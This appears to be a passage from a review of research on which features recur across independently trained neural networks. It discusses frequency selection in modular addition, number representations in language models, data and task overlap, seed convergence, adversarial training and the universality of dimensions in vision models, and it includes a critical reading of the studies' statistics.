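### Which frequencies survive training

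If every frequency is equally useful, something other than the task must determine which ones a network learns. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) traced this to the starting weights. Their networks began with random embeddings, which contain a little of every frequency, and ended with only three to five frequencies. They measured the initial strength of each frequency in ten random embeddings, then trained 50 networks from each embedding, varying the other starting weights and the data. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and how often it survived was 0.85. A frequency nearly always survived when they made it much stronger at the start, and rarely survived when they made it much weaker.

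They also trained a classifier to predict from each frequency's initial strength and early growth whether it would survive, but this is much weaker evidence than the intervention. The classifier was right 83.8% of the time. If four of 29 frequencies survive, always predicting failure is right 86% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless the researchers balanced the two groups.

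*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified network that each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies and ends with one. The remaining frequency is the one that starts strongest and whose input and output waves are best aligned. In the paper's experiment with a modulus of 23, a network of 512 neurons learned all 11 frequencies. If each neuron's frequency were random, a network of 20 neurons would miss one or two on average, while one of 512 would almost never miss any. In a network that large, the seed determines which frequency each neuron learns but hardly affects which frequencies the whole network learns. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that random initialization spreads neurons evenly over the representations of any group in which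 order doesn't matter, which excludes S₅.

Network design probably explains why the networks that He and colleagues trained learned all 11 frequencies, while those that Ding and colleagues trained learned four out of 29. The former had fixed inputs and one hidden layer, and the latter had trainable embeddings and two hidden layers. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with fixed inputs and one hidden layer learn every frequency, but that adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, though they don't know why.

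Two networks that learn every frequency share all of them. If two networks each learn four of 29 at random, each frequency in one has a 4/29 chance of appearing in the other, so they share about 14% on average. One design choice could therefore reduce the expected overlap between seeds from 100% to 14%. A forecaster who knew only the recipe could predict that average but not which frequencies would recur. Predicting those would require the starting weights.

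Other choices can lead a network to favor some frequencies over others. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) reports that networks trained to combine whole sequences of operations learn the representations in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded. If the encoding favors some representations, it may be possible to predict which ones come first from a recipe that includes the encoding. The task itself does little to restrict the frequencies, since *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a wide enough ReLU network can add correctly with any choice of nonzero frequencies.

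### Easy and hard features

Modular addition is unusual because its competing features are equally hard to learn. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used artificial data with controlled features and difficulty, and found that easy features led to more consistent representations across runs than hard ones did. This was an early sign that properties of the feature, as well as the model, might help predict which features recur. The counts for S₅ only partly support this idea, since a representation's size was a poor guide to how often networks learned it.

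A follow-up, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), used images of objects with ten possible colors, ten textures and ten shapes. It reports that how networks represent a feature depends partly on factors such as the feature's complexity and when it is learned. This complicates the 2020 result because, if networks use more of their activity for easy features, a similarity score that gives most weight to high-variance directions will make runs look consistent even if the hard features differ.

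### How the level of description changes the answer

We can calculate linear CKA, one of the earlier measures, for two networks with a modulus of 59 whose embeddings each contain four equally large circles. Circles of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of numbers, so the CKA between the embeddings is the number of shared frequencies divided by four. If each seed leads to a random set of frequencies, about 53% of pairs share none, so their CKA is exactly zero. Even the weakest of the four claims about universality, that the networks have similar overall geometry, would be false for such a pair, although both networks add perfectly and by the same general method. They would match completely if each were described only as "rotations at a few frequencies".

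The optimizer also strongly influences how many neurons a network uses. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with a modulus of 31 that grokked, meaning that they memorized the training examples first and worked on new ones only much later. With Adam, a common optimizer, about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer effectively took part in the computation. When the training signal was rescaled to be equally strong for every neuron, the number rose to 254, and test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. All the networks that grokked used the same kind of rotations, and the number of neurons varied little between seeds. The optimizer therefore determined how many neurons carried out the same general method, while in experiments like Ding's the seed determined the frequencies.

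Forecasters therefore have to specify a level of description before their forecasts can be right or wrong. Universality is usually easier to find with a more abstract description, but such a description may be less useful because it would not help a team that wants to reuse a filter for one feature.

It is less clear how much of the randomness carries over to natural data. The frequencies in modular addition are interchangeable, like eigenmodes with equal eigenvalues, so the seed determines which ones a network learns. French and Finnish differ in how common they are in a body of text and in which words they predict, so they are not interchangeable. S₅ is closer to this case, and its representations did recur at different rates. Language models also learn addition, and their tokenizer is another setting that could affect the method they learn. Small tasks can't show how rarity affects recurrence,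 because their datasets usually contain every pair of numbers equally often.

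## Training experiments that change one condition at a time

To find out what makes features recur in networks trained on real text and images, researchers can train several networks that differ in one condition, such as the optimizer, and compare what they learn. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for language models with about 300 million parameters. They varied the data, architecture, optimizer and tokenizer, and examined how each model represented numbers.

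### Two kinds of periodic number features

Most of the experiments used the Llama-3 tokenizer, which has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. Fu and colleagues trained most of their models on about 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, then looked for patterns in the embeddings, or input vectors, of these 1,000 number tokens.

Their first test looks for repetition. If e(n) is the embedding of the number n, the strength of a pattern that repeats every T numbers is

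P(T) = ‖Σₙ e(n) e^(−2πin/T)‖² / 1000

The exponential goes around a circle once every T numbers. The terms add up if the embeddings repeat with the same period and mostly cancel otherwise. A spike is a value of P(T) well above those of neighboring frequencies. Every model trained on natural text, including transformers, recurrent networks and simple word embeddings, had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. A plain count of how often each number appears in the text had them too, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

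The second test asks whether a simple classifier, called a linear probe, can read a number's remainder from its embedding. The remainder modulo 10 is the last digit, and the remainder modulo 2 says whether the number is odd or even. Fu and colleagues scored the probe by

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

written as a percentage, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 100. A score of 85 for last digits means that the probe is right roughly 87% of the time. Fu and colleagues call the recurrence of spikes across models spectral convergence, and the recurrence of separable remainders geometric convergence.

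Spikes don't guarantee separable remainders, because they depend only on the average embedding of each class. Suppose each embedding is a single number,

e(n) = (n mod 10) + B × ⌊n/10⌋

where ⌊n/10⌋ is n with its last digit removed. If B is 0.001, every number ending in 7 lies between 7 and 7.1, and the probe can separate the ten classes perfectly. If B is 20, the number 37 lies at 67, 38 at 68 and 47 at 87, so the last digits run from 0 to 9 over and over along the line. The probe can cut the line into at most ten intervals, which limits its accuracy to 10.9%. The averages of the ten classes are equally far apart in both cases, so the power at period 10 is the same. The reverse failure can't occur with this kind of probe. If there is no power at period 10 or its harmonics, the ten averages coincide, and the probe learns nothing.

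After training, a Transformer scored 96 for remainders modulo 2 and 85 modulo 10. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM, a much older recurrent design, stayed at chance on every remainder, even though it had more power at period 10 than the Transformer. The LSTM's embeddings of numbers with the same last digit differed so much that the classes overlapped.

A spectrum is therefore weak evidence that two models have learned the same thing about numbers. A forecast of spikes at 2, 5 and 10 would nearly always be right, but a count of the words in the training text would also predict them. It is more useful to predict whether a model's embeddings will separate last digits. But Fu and colleagues tested each model separately and did not match features between models. Two models could both separate the last digits while arranging them differently, so the result is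 closer to a shared subspace than to a single shared feature.

The scores also varied with the modulus. The Transformer scored 34.9 modulo 4 and near zero modulo 3, 7 and 9. It scored 63.5 modulo 5, lower than its score modulo 10, even though a number's last digit determines its remainder modulo 5. This is possible because a boundary that separates numbers ending in 3 from the rest may not separate numbers ending in 3 or 8 from the rest.

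### What the training text has to contain

Fu and colleagues tested which information in the text produced the separable remainders by removing one kind at a time while keeping the Transformer and its optimizer fixed. In one version they cut sequences into short windows to limit the model's context. In another they divided sequences into segments that contained at most one, two or eight numbers, and prevented the model from using text from other segments. In a third they replaced the numbers in each document with a run of numbers from elsewhere, in the original order. In the most destructive version they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the numbers' overall frequencies.

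| Change | Information removed | Score modulo 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | Some interaction between numbers | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | Most interaction between numbers | 53.0 |
| One number per segment | All interaction between numbers | 45.0 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | Distant context | 72.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | All but nearby context | 51.7 |
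| Windows of 4 tokens | All but nearby context | 47.4 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | All but one neighboring token | 40.6 |
| Numbers from elsewhere | Link between a number and its surrounding text | 28.8 |
| Numbers redrawn at random | Everything but frequency | Chance |

The spikes remained after every change, so word frequencies are enough to produce them. Separable remainders require information about which words and numbers occur together, which fits the co-occurrence theory of features. But two methods that use only co-occurrence, word2vec and a table of weighted pair counts, scored 29.3 and 27.1 on the same text. The Transformer scored higher even when it was given only one number at a time, so it must have used information in the context that those methods miss.

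Limiting a segment to one number prevents interaction between numbers, but it also makes the segment shorter than the original sequence. The experiment with windows shows that shorter context lowers the score by itself, so some of the drop from 85.4 to 45.0 may come from lost context rather than lost interaction.

Fu and colleagues also trained the original model and the one previously trained on random numbers to do long addition. The original learned faster, and they suggest that better-organized embeddings could improve performance. That is plausible, but the other model's earlier training data contained no meaningful uses of numbers, so it may have lacked other useful information about numbers as well as separable remainders.

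### Architecture and optimizer

The LSTM's failure looks like an effect of architecture, although the LSTM differed from the Transformer in several ways at once. It had 101 million parameters outside the embeddings, compared with the Transformer's 189 million, and it lacked the other designs' normalization steps and their residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference.

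When Fu and colleagues added residual connections to the LSTM, its score rose from chance to 85 for modulo 2 and 39 for modulo 10. This is better evidence than the original comparison because only one component changed. The variation among numbers with the same last digit also became more even across directions, with the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest falling from 8,569 to 1,048. The LSTM still scored well below the Transformer for modulo 10, so residual connections explain only part of the difference. Describing an architecture as "recurrent" would have been too broad for a forecast, since two recent recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, did well.

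The optimizer comparison used AdamW, a version of Adam with modified weight decay, and Muon, which makes each update to a weight matrix about equally strong in every direction.

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 | +13.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 | +8.1 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 | −3.4 |

These are scores modulo 10. Muon raised the scores of two architectures and slightly lowered the third's, so the optimizer's effect depends on the architecture. Adding the Transformer's gain to Mamba-2's AdamW score would give a prediction of 93.4 for Mamba-2 with Muon, which is almost 17 points too high.

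Muon's effect on the embeddings must also have been indirect, because in the runs labeled Muon, AdamW still updated the embeddings and Muon updated only the weight matrices inside the layers. The difference for Mamba-2 is small enough that chance could explain it. Fu and colleagues averaged each score over 30 fits of the probe, using three seeds and ten ways of splitting the numbers. The seeds appear to have been the probe's. In that case, the average doesn't show how much the scores would change if someone retrained the language models.

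Two other papers support the broader claim that the optimizer affects which features a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that when image classifiers could predict the label from either of two features, those trained with Muon relied more on one and those trained with gradient descent relied more on the other, although both had seen identical data. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) also reports systematic differences between Muon, Adam and SGD when the architecture and training budget are the same. If two networks share a feature but it is much weaker in one of them, their CKA could be lower.

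### How the tokenizer affects addition

To test the tokenizer, Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch only on addition problems. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer split into groups of three. In 617,482 + 250,731, each number becomes two tokens. The last groups add up to 1,213, so the model must output 213 and carry 1. The first groups plus the carry add up to 868. Each output token is therefore a sum that wraps around at 1,000, as in modular addition. These models use the same vectors for input and output embeddings, so training them to produce the right remainder directly shapes the embeddings.

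All the models trained on this version had the same spikes and nearly perfect probe scores for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, with either optimizer. In a second version, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, so each was a single token and the sum never wrapped around. The spectra of models trained on this second version varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, only one of the two seeds produced a model that eventually solved new problems. The second task doesn't favor a period of 10, because its examples are correct whether arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, at 1,111 or not at all.

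The two versions also differ in the size of the numbers and in how often the training data repeat. There are only about 500,000 problems with three-digit sums, and the model trained on each about 1,000 times. In a cleaner comparison, Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers, one that splits numbers into groups of three digits and one that gives most numbers a single token. Only models with the first tokenizer developed the spikes and separable remainders. But the second tokenizer needs up to a million number tokens, so each appears much less often in training, which could explain some of the effect.

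The base in which the numbers are written also affects which features a network learns. In six-digit addition, base 10 led to separable remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, and base 15 to remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. Base 16 led to spikes at arbitrary frequencies and no separable remainders. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15, unlike 16, are products of two numbers with no common factor, which lets a network split the problem into independent parts. Three bases are too few to confirm this explanation, but it could be tested on others. If it is right, base 14 should give remainders modulo 2 and 7, and base 9 should give none.

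Models trained on ordinary text probably learn their number features differently, since those features appeared without any addition problems. Fu and colleagues also probed eight released models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and all of them scored above 98 on remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. Scores on remainders modulo 7 were near or below chance for every model up to 8 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.4. Size may be the reason, but DeepSeek-V3 also differs from the others in its data, architecture and training.

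No one seems to have run a similar test of how the tokenizer affects features in general. Suitable models may already exist. *TokEval* (2026) describes language models with 1.27 billion parameters trained with 46 tokenizer configurations, with the architecture, data and other settings held constant within each of two series. These models were trained to evaluate tokenizers, though, not to compare their features.

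### Shared examples and shared tasks

Fu and colleagues changed what the training text contained. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, instead changed the fraction of training examples that two models shared, α, from 0 to 1. The models in each pair had the same architecture and datasets of equal size. For images, they applied this fraction to each class, so with α = 0.4, 40% of the cat pictures in one model's dataset were also in the other's. For text, they cut a corpus into 80 blocks and divided the blocks between the two models. They used ten seeds for each image dataset and six for each text dataset.

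The models were ResNet-18 image classifiers, a network that compresses and regenerates images, and small language models trained on Shakespeare or children's stories. In nearly all cases, linear CKA between the two models rose with α, both on new examples of the kind used in training and on unfamiliar inputs, such as photographs of house numbers for a model trained on animals and vehicles. The image-regenerating network showed some exceptions, which Li, Vu and colleagues attribute to its small capacity. They did not correct CKA for chance, but model width stayed the same across levels of overlap in each comparison, so it can't explain the trend.

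At α = 0, the two models had no training examples in common, but their examples still came from the same source. Two collections of web pages can likewise share no pages and still contain the same proportion of French. The data-overlap experiment therefore tested the effect of training on different examples from the same source, but not the effect of changing the mix of content, such as giving one model a tenth as much French.

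Li, Vu and colleagues then varied the task. They first gave each model a set of image classes or text collections and changed how many of these the two sets shared. More overlap again raised CKA in most cases, but it also raised the number of shared examples. For two image datasets, CKA on the shared classes was instead higher when the overlap was low. Li, Vu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the activations were more spread out at high overlap, where they covered a larger area in a two-dimensional plot. This explanation is doubtful, because CKA ignores overall scale. A more likely cause is that the test images came from the shared classes, so the number of classes in the test also changed with the overlap.

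Their second approach separates the task from the examples. They built a dataset of 800,000 images, called ColorShapeDigit800K, in which each image contains a shape, a digit and a color. Both models see exactly the same images, and only the labels differ:

- With no overlap, A learns to name the shape and B the digit.
- With partial overlap, each model learns two properties, of which they share one. For example, A might learn shape and digit while B learns shape and color.
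- With full overlap, both models learn all three properties.

CKA rose from each level to the next, although the images never changed. This is direct evidence that the objective influences how similar two networks become. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of overlap, because the tasks also became more detailed, going from 8 or 10 classes at the lowest level to 800 at the highest. The multitask hypothesis of Huh and colleagues predicts that more demanding tasks would increase similarity by themselves. Li, Vu and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by training two models to name only the shape, which would give full overlap with just eight classes.

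The mutual information between the level of overlap and CKA was 0.360 for shared examples, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 when both increased together. Mutual information measures how much we learn about one quantity by knowing the other, and it is zero if they are unrelated. Here it measures how closely CKA follows the overlap, not how much CKA changes, so it would be high even if CKA rose only from 0.90 to 0.91, as long as the rise was perfectly consistent. The task experiment also used different images and fewer levels of overlap than the other experiments, so its higher value compared with shared examples doesn't show that tasks matter more than examples.

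Networks can retain some similarity even when their objectives differ greatly. Simon and colleagues cite earlier work in which image networks trained with labels learned representations similar to those of networks trained without them. Networks trained on objects and networks trained on places also learned similar representations. A forecast would need to include how much similarity remains in such cases, and Li, Vu and colleagues provide a direction but no general formula.

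### Seeds, size and length of training

Language models that differ only in their seed do not grow steadily more alike during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five seeds of Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They gave the models the same text and compared the probabilities that two seeds assigned to the next token. Their measure of convergence is

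conv = −average of Σₛ p_A(s) log(p_A(s) / p_B(s))

where s runs over all possible next tokens. The sum is the KL divergence, so conv falls further below zero as the two models' predictions differ more. It compares output distributions, not features, and models with nearly equal outputs can have different features.

Similarity went through four phases:

1. Up to about step 16, all the models gave nearly equal probability to every token, and their similarity hardly changed.
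2. Between steps 16 and 256, the models quickly became more alike as they learned how common each token is. They mostly ignored the context.
3. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they quickly became less alike as they started to use the context.
4. From about step 2,000 until the last checkpoint at step 128,000, the larger models slowly became more alike again.

The models' predictions improved throughout, including in the third phase, but two models can both improve while their predictions become less similar. Suppose a word should have a probability of 50% in some sentence. At step 256, both models might give it 1%, which is its overall frequency. If model A then raises this to 40% and model B to 10%, both are closer to 50% but further from each other. This counts against using longer training or lower loss as a simple predictor of sharing, at least for outputs.

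Larger models reconverged faster in the fourth phase. The smallest ones barely reconverged, and finished training about as different as they had been at the start. This agrees with the capacity hypothesis, although the larger models also used different learning rates. The three smallest sizes had the same learning rate and still differed in how much they converged, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation. The fourth phase began around when the models became better at using earlier text to predict later text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that the mechanism behind this ability, attention heads that continue repeated patterns, may help stabilize training, but they only observed that the two changes happen together.

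Similarity across seeds also varied widely around the average, depending on the token. Predictions of common tokens stayed fairly similar after step 256, while predictions of rare tokens diverged sharply and ended up less alike than before training. Function words, such as "the" and "of", converged more than nouns, adjectives and verbs. Because function words are also common, Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression that included frequency, part of speech and model size together. From around step 256, frequency still had an effect, with a coefficient of about 0.05 on its logarithm. If the logarithm is natural, a token ten times rarer has a KL divergence about 0.12 higher. For comparison, tokens in the middle of the range had a divergence of about 0.41.

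This is the closest these experiments come to an answer about rare features, and it suggests that the French latent would be less likely to recur if French were rare. But Fehlauer and colleagues compared different tokens within the same text and did not change any token's frequency. Rare tokens may be harder to predict for other reasons, and a feature such as French is active across many tokens, some of them common. They also used a small sample of 4,662 tokens from mostly English text.

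The later phases don't seem to be specific to Pythia. Fehlauer and colleagues saw the same divergence and slow reconvergence in MultiBERT, a set of models that fill in missing words. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) also reports consistent phases across models, including 18 newly trained ones that covered three architectures with six seeds each. Models with the same seed read the same text in the same order, which is a good way to isolate the effect of architecture, but this comparison, too, measures behavior, not features.

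There is some evidence that further training does not erase earlier differences in internal representations. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), small image networks with different training histories reached the same accuracy on handwritten digits but had different representations, as measured by CKA, after 50,000 updates. Longer training might eventually have made the representations converge. But if the order of the data also has lasting effects in large models, a forecast would need to include the history of a training run as well as its length.

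### Training against adversarial examples

An older result is that changing the objective to adversarial training makes vision networks more alike. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that causes a network to misclassify it. In adversarial training, developers generate such examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. The size of the largest change they allow is called ε. A larger ε makes the network more robust but usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

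*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported that networks with different architectures become more similar as they become more robust. It also argued that ordinary comparisons overestimate similarity. If one network recognizes cats by their ears and another by their tails, both will respond to most pictures of cats, because most show ears and tails. To avoid this, the researchers started with a picture of something else, such as a toucan, and altered it until it produced the same activations in the first network as a picture of a cat. The altered picture should contain only the cat features that the first network uses. They then tested how the second network responded to it.

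In a post about the work, *a better index of similarity*, Jones reports an average CKA of 0.67 for nine ordinary architectures on ImageNet photographs and much lower scores on the altered images. Robust networks were more alike by this stricter test. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed nearly the same measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* and found a similar effect on smaller photographs. Adversarial training increased similarity between different architectures and between networks trained on two different datasets.

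A later test supports only part of the original claim. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, compared networks at several levels of robustness on three datasets, using four similarity measures. On ImageNet, all four measures rose with robustness, so the finding did not depend on CKA. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, similarity on ordinary images showed no consistent trend, and only a nearest-neighbor measure correlated significantly with robustness. On the altered images, similarity rose with robustness for all three datasets.

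However, more robust networks agreed less often when predicting the class of an ordinary image, and differences in accuracy were too small to explain this. Klabunde and colleagues found that the networks' representations were about as similar on images where the predictions disagreed as on other images. They then removed the final classification layer from each of the most robust ImageNet networks and trained a new one on the existing representations. With the new layers, the networks' predictions agreed more than before, so much of the disagreement seems to have come from the original final layers.

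The effect of adversarial training therefore depends on which part of the network we compare. If similar representations can lead to different predictions, the divergence between seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues found in the third phase does not prove that the seeds' features diverged.

### Untested combinations and missing features

Changing one condition at a time reveals little about how the conditions' effects combine. Seven conditions with two settings each give 128 possible recipes, but a study that starts from one recipe and changes each condition separately covers only eight. Those eight would be enough if the effects were additive, but the comparison of Muon and AdamW suggests they aren't. That comparison is one of the few experiments here that tested a combination. Nobody has tested, for example, whether the number of shared examples matters less in larger models, as the capacity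 hypothesis would suggest.

The models are also small. The largest in the main controlled comparisons had about 410 million parameters, and those of Li, Vu and colleagues were smaller. Separable last digits also occur in much larger released models, but this doesn't show that the optimizer or the text would have the same effect at that scale.

The choice of features is a more serious limit on predicting individual features. Fu and colleagues studied only numbers, which have an exact order and digits that a tokenizer can be matched to. They suggest testing days and months next. The other experiments compared whole layers or outputs, and none matched individual SAE latents between models while changing a training condition. None trained models with different amounts of one topic either, so the effect of a tenfold cut in French training text remains unmeasured.

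The table lists the main effects. A higher probe score means a model separates the remainders better, and a lower KL divergence means two models make more similar predictions.

| Condition | Manipulation | Outcome measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the data | Fu and colleagues removed context or links between numbers and text | Probe score modulo 10 | Fell from 85.4 to between 77.2 and chance; spikes remained |
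| Shared examples | Li, Vu and colleagues varied overlap from 0 to 100% | Linear CKA | Rose with overlap, with some exceptions |
| Objective: labels | Li, Vu and colleagues changed the labels on identical images | Linear CKA | Rose as labels overlapped more, but the number of classes rose too |
| Objective: robustness | Klabunde and colleagues compared levels of adversarial training | Four similarity measures and agreement between predictions | Similarity rose on ImageNet but not consistently elsewhere; agreement fell |
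| Architecture | Fu and colleagues compared four designs and added residual connections to the LSTM | Probe score modulo 10 | 70 to 85 for three designs; LSTM rose from chance to 39 |
| Optimizer | Fu and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW | Probe score modulo 10 | Muon 13.3 and 8.1 points higher in two designs, 3.4 lower in a third |
| Tokenizer | Fu and colleagues split numbers into several tokens or used one | Probe scores after training on addition | High modulo 2, 5 and 10 with several tokens; near chance with one |
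| Size | Fehlauer and colleagues compared 14 million to 410 million parameters | KL divergence between seeds | Larger models reconverged faster; the smallest did not |
| Training length | Fehlauer and colleagues compared checkpoints up to step 128,000 | KL divergence between seeds | Fell, rose sharply, then fell slowly in larger models |

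## Comparisons of released vision models

Controlled training experiments isolate one condition at a time, but they cover few designs and mostly small networks. Researchers can cover many more designs by comparing networks that others have released, but these networks usually differ in several ways at once. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 released networks and scored how consistently each feature recurs.

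### Scoring 8,100 dimensions

The pool contains 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, nine MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolution nor attention) and three hybrids. Some learned from labeled photographs, some from photographs without labels, and some by matching images with captions. Mahner and colleagues ran the same 22,248 photographs (12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object) through each model and recorded the activations of the last layer before the output.

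They did not train SAEs. For each model, they calculated the similarity of every pair of images,

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where zᵢ is the activation vector for image i and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then approximated this table with 50 dimensions:

Sᵢⱼ ≈ Σₖ wᵢₖ wⱼₖ

Each dimension k is a list of 22,248 nonnegative loadings, one per image. For example, a dimension with high loadings for pictures of food raises the predicted similarity of any two pictures of food. Every model's dimensions refer to the same images, so they can be compared without first aligning the models' activation spaces.

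Mahner and colleagues compared each pair of models by matching the models' dimensions one to one with the Hungarian algorithm. The similarity of two matched dimensions is the squared cosine between their lists of loadings. The researchers then shuffled the images to correct each similarity for chance, much as Gröger and colleagues did. A dimension's universality is its average corrected similarity across the other 161 models.

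The scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54, with an average of 0.196. When the researchers factorized the same model repeatedly from different starting points, the median agreement between runs was 0.84. The highest score was 64% of that median, which serves as a ceiling on the scores.

That percentage is only a rough guide. The ceiling varied from 0.23 to 0.995 between dimensions, and if the top-scoring dimension had a ceiling of 0.95, its score would be only 57% of that ceiling. On the other hand, the researchers repeated only the factorization, without retraining any networks. Two networks trained with the same recipe would probably agree less than two factorizations of one network, so the ceiling for trained models should be lower than 0.84.

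Different patterns of matches across models can also give a dimension the same average score. A score of 0.54 could mean a moderate match in every model, or a match of 0.84 in 64% of them and no match in the rest.

### Category content as a predictor

The best predictor of whether a dimension recurred was its content. Mahner and colleagues measured how closely each dimension follows object categories by

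η² = variation between categories / total variation

which is 1 if all 12 pictures of each object have the same loading. Across the 8,100 dimensions, the rank correlation between η² and universality was 0.63. Differences between categories made up about 78% of the variation in the most universal tenth of dimensions, but only about 29% in the least universal tenth.

Human raters also found shared concepts more often in dimensions with high universality. They looked at the 64 images with the highest loadings on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and judged whether the images shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78% of the dimensions with low universality and 4% of those with high universality. Of the high-universality dimensions, 80% involved a shared concept. The raters often disagreed with each other, but a test without raters supports the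 result. Universality had a rank correlation of 0.68 with how well the categories' positions in WordNet predicted a dimension, and of about zero with how well simple image statistics such as color and contrast predicted it.

This is promising for feature-level forecasts because a researcher can calculate η² from model A alone. A rank correlation of 0.63 corresponds to about 40% of the variation in ranks, a lot for one property. But part of the correlation might come from dimensions that are unstable even within a single model. Such dimensions would tend to have low universality and might also look meaningless to raters. Dividing each dimension's score by its own ceiling would help show how much of the correlation comes from this instability.

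The relationship also depends on the layer. Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, comparing each layer with layers at the same relative depth in other models. Average universality was 0.377 near the input, almost twice its value in the last layer, although raters labeled only 3% of the early dimensions as purely semantic. Within the early layers, dimensions with more conceptual content still recurred somewhat more often, but the rank correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.61 in the last layer. A rule that semantic features recur more often would therefore be wrong when comparing an early feature with a late one.

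A dimension's importance was almost uncorrelated with its universality (ρ = 0.01). Removing a universal dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarity table about as much as removing a model-specific one. This is surprising because we might have expected a clear positive correlation by analogy with word co-occurrence, where strong patterns should recur more reliably than weak ones.

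### Size, accuracy and architecture

A model's universality, averaged over its 50 dimensions, had almost no correlation with its number of parameters (r = 0.08). It also had almost no correlation with accuracy on ImageNet among the 101 models with published accuracies (ρ = −0.04). Among 64 models trained to classify ImageNet photographs, architecture type had no statistically significant effect on universality.

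The correlation of 0.08 between size and universality is evidence against a strong effect of size in this pool, but it does not directly test the capacity hypothesis. That hypothesis predicts that pairs of large models share more features, while a model's universality is an average over partners of all sizes. Suppose half the pool is large, each pair of large models scores 0.4, and every other pair scores 0.2. Large models would then average about 0.3 and small ones 0.2, so averaging would halve the difference. Comparing pairs of large models with pairs of small ones would be a better test.

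The same problem affects any forecast about a pair of models that is based on these scores. Two models could each have low universality and still share nearly all their features with each other, if both are unlike the rest of the pool.

### Does no design choice matter?

Mahner and colleagues conclude that "no single inductive bias accounts for universality", where an inductive bias means architecture, objective or training data. Their data support this in the sense that universal dimensions don't depend on any particular design, since 80% of models had at least one dimension in the top quarter of all scores. The data do not support the stronger reading that design choices make no difference to how much a model shares with other models.

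The table lists their main comparisons between groups of models. The effect size ω² estimates the fraction of the variation between models that the grouping explains, and g is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. The researchers corrected their p-values for multiple testing, apparently by multiplying them by five. The last column shows the p-values with this correction undone.

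| Comparison | Models | Effect size | Corrected p | Uncorrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four types of architecture | 64 | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Four groups of Taskonomy tasks | 23 | ω² = 0.60 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Contrastive or other self-supervised training | 10 | g = 1.76 | 0.065 | 0.013 |
| Training with images, captions or both | 9 | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet-1K or the larger ImageNet-21K | 12 | g = −0.18 | > 0.99 | 0.75 |

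The clearest result comes from Taskonomy, a benchmark in which 25 networks with the same architecture learned different tasks from the same images. The analysis left out two networks that were alone in their task groups. Networks that learned to recognize objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those that learned two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise had the least. Scores for individual tasks differed by up to 0.125, which is large compared with the whole pool's average of 0.196. An objective can therefore substantially affect how universal a network's dimensions are when architecture and images stay the same.

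The other two comparisons of objectives are too small to show that the objective doesn't matter. Contrastive training teaches a network to give similar activations to altered copies of one picture and different activations to different pictures. Networks trained this way scored an estimated 1.76 standard deviations higher than networks trained with other self-supervised objectives (objectives that need no labels). A standard approximation, assuming groups of about equal size, gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 3.2. The difference was not significant after correction, but the best estimate is a very large effect. The comparison of images, captions or both had an ω² of 0.38, far larger than the value for architecture, but it included only nine models, too few to show whether that estimate is real or a result of chance.

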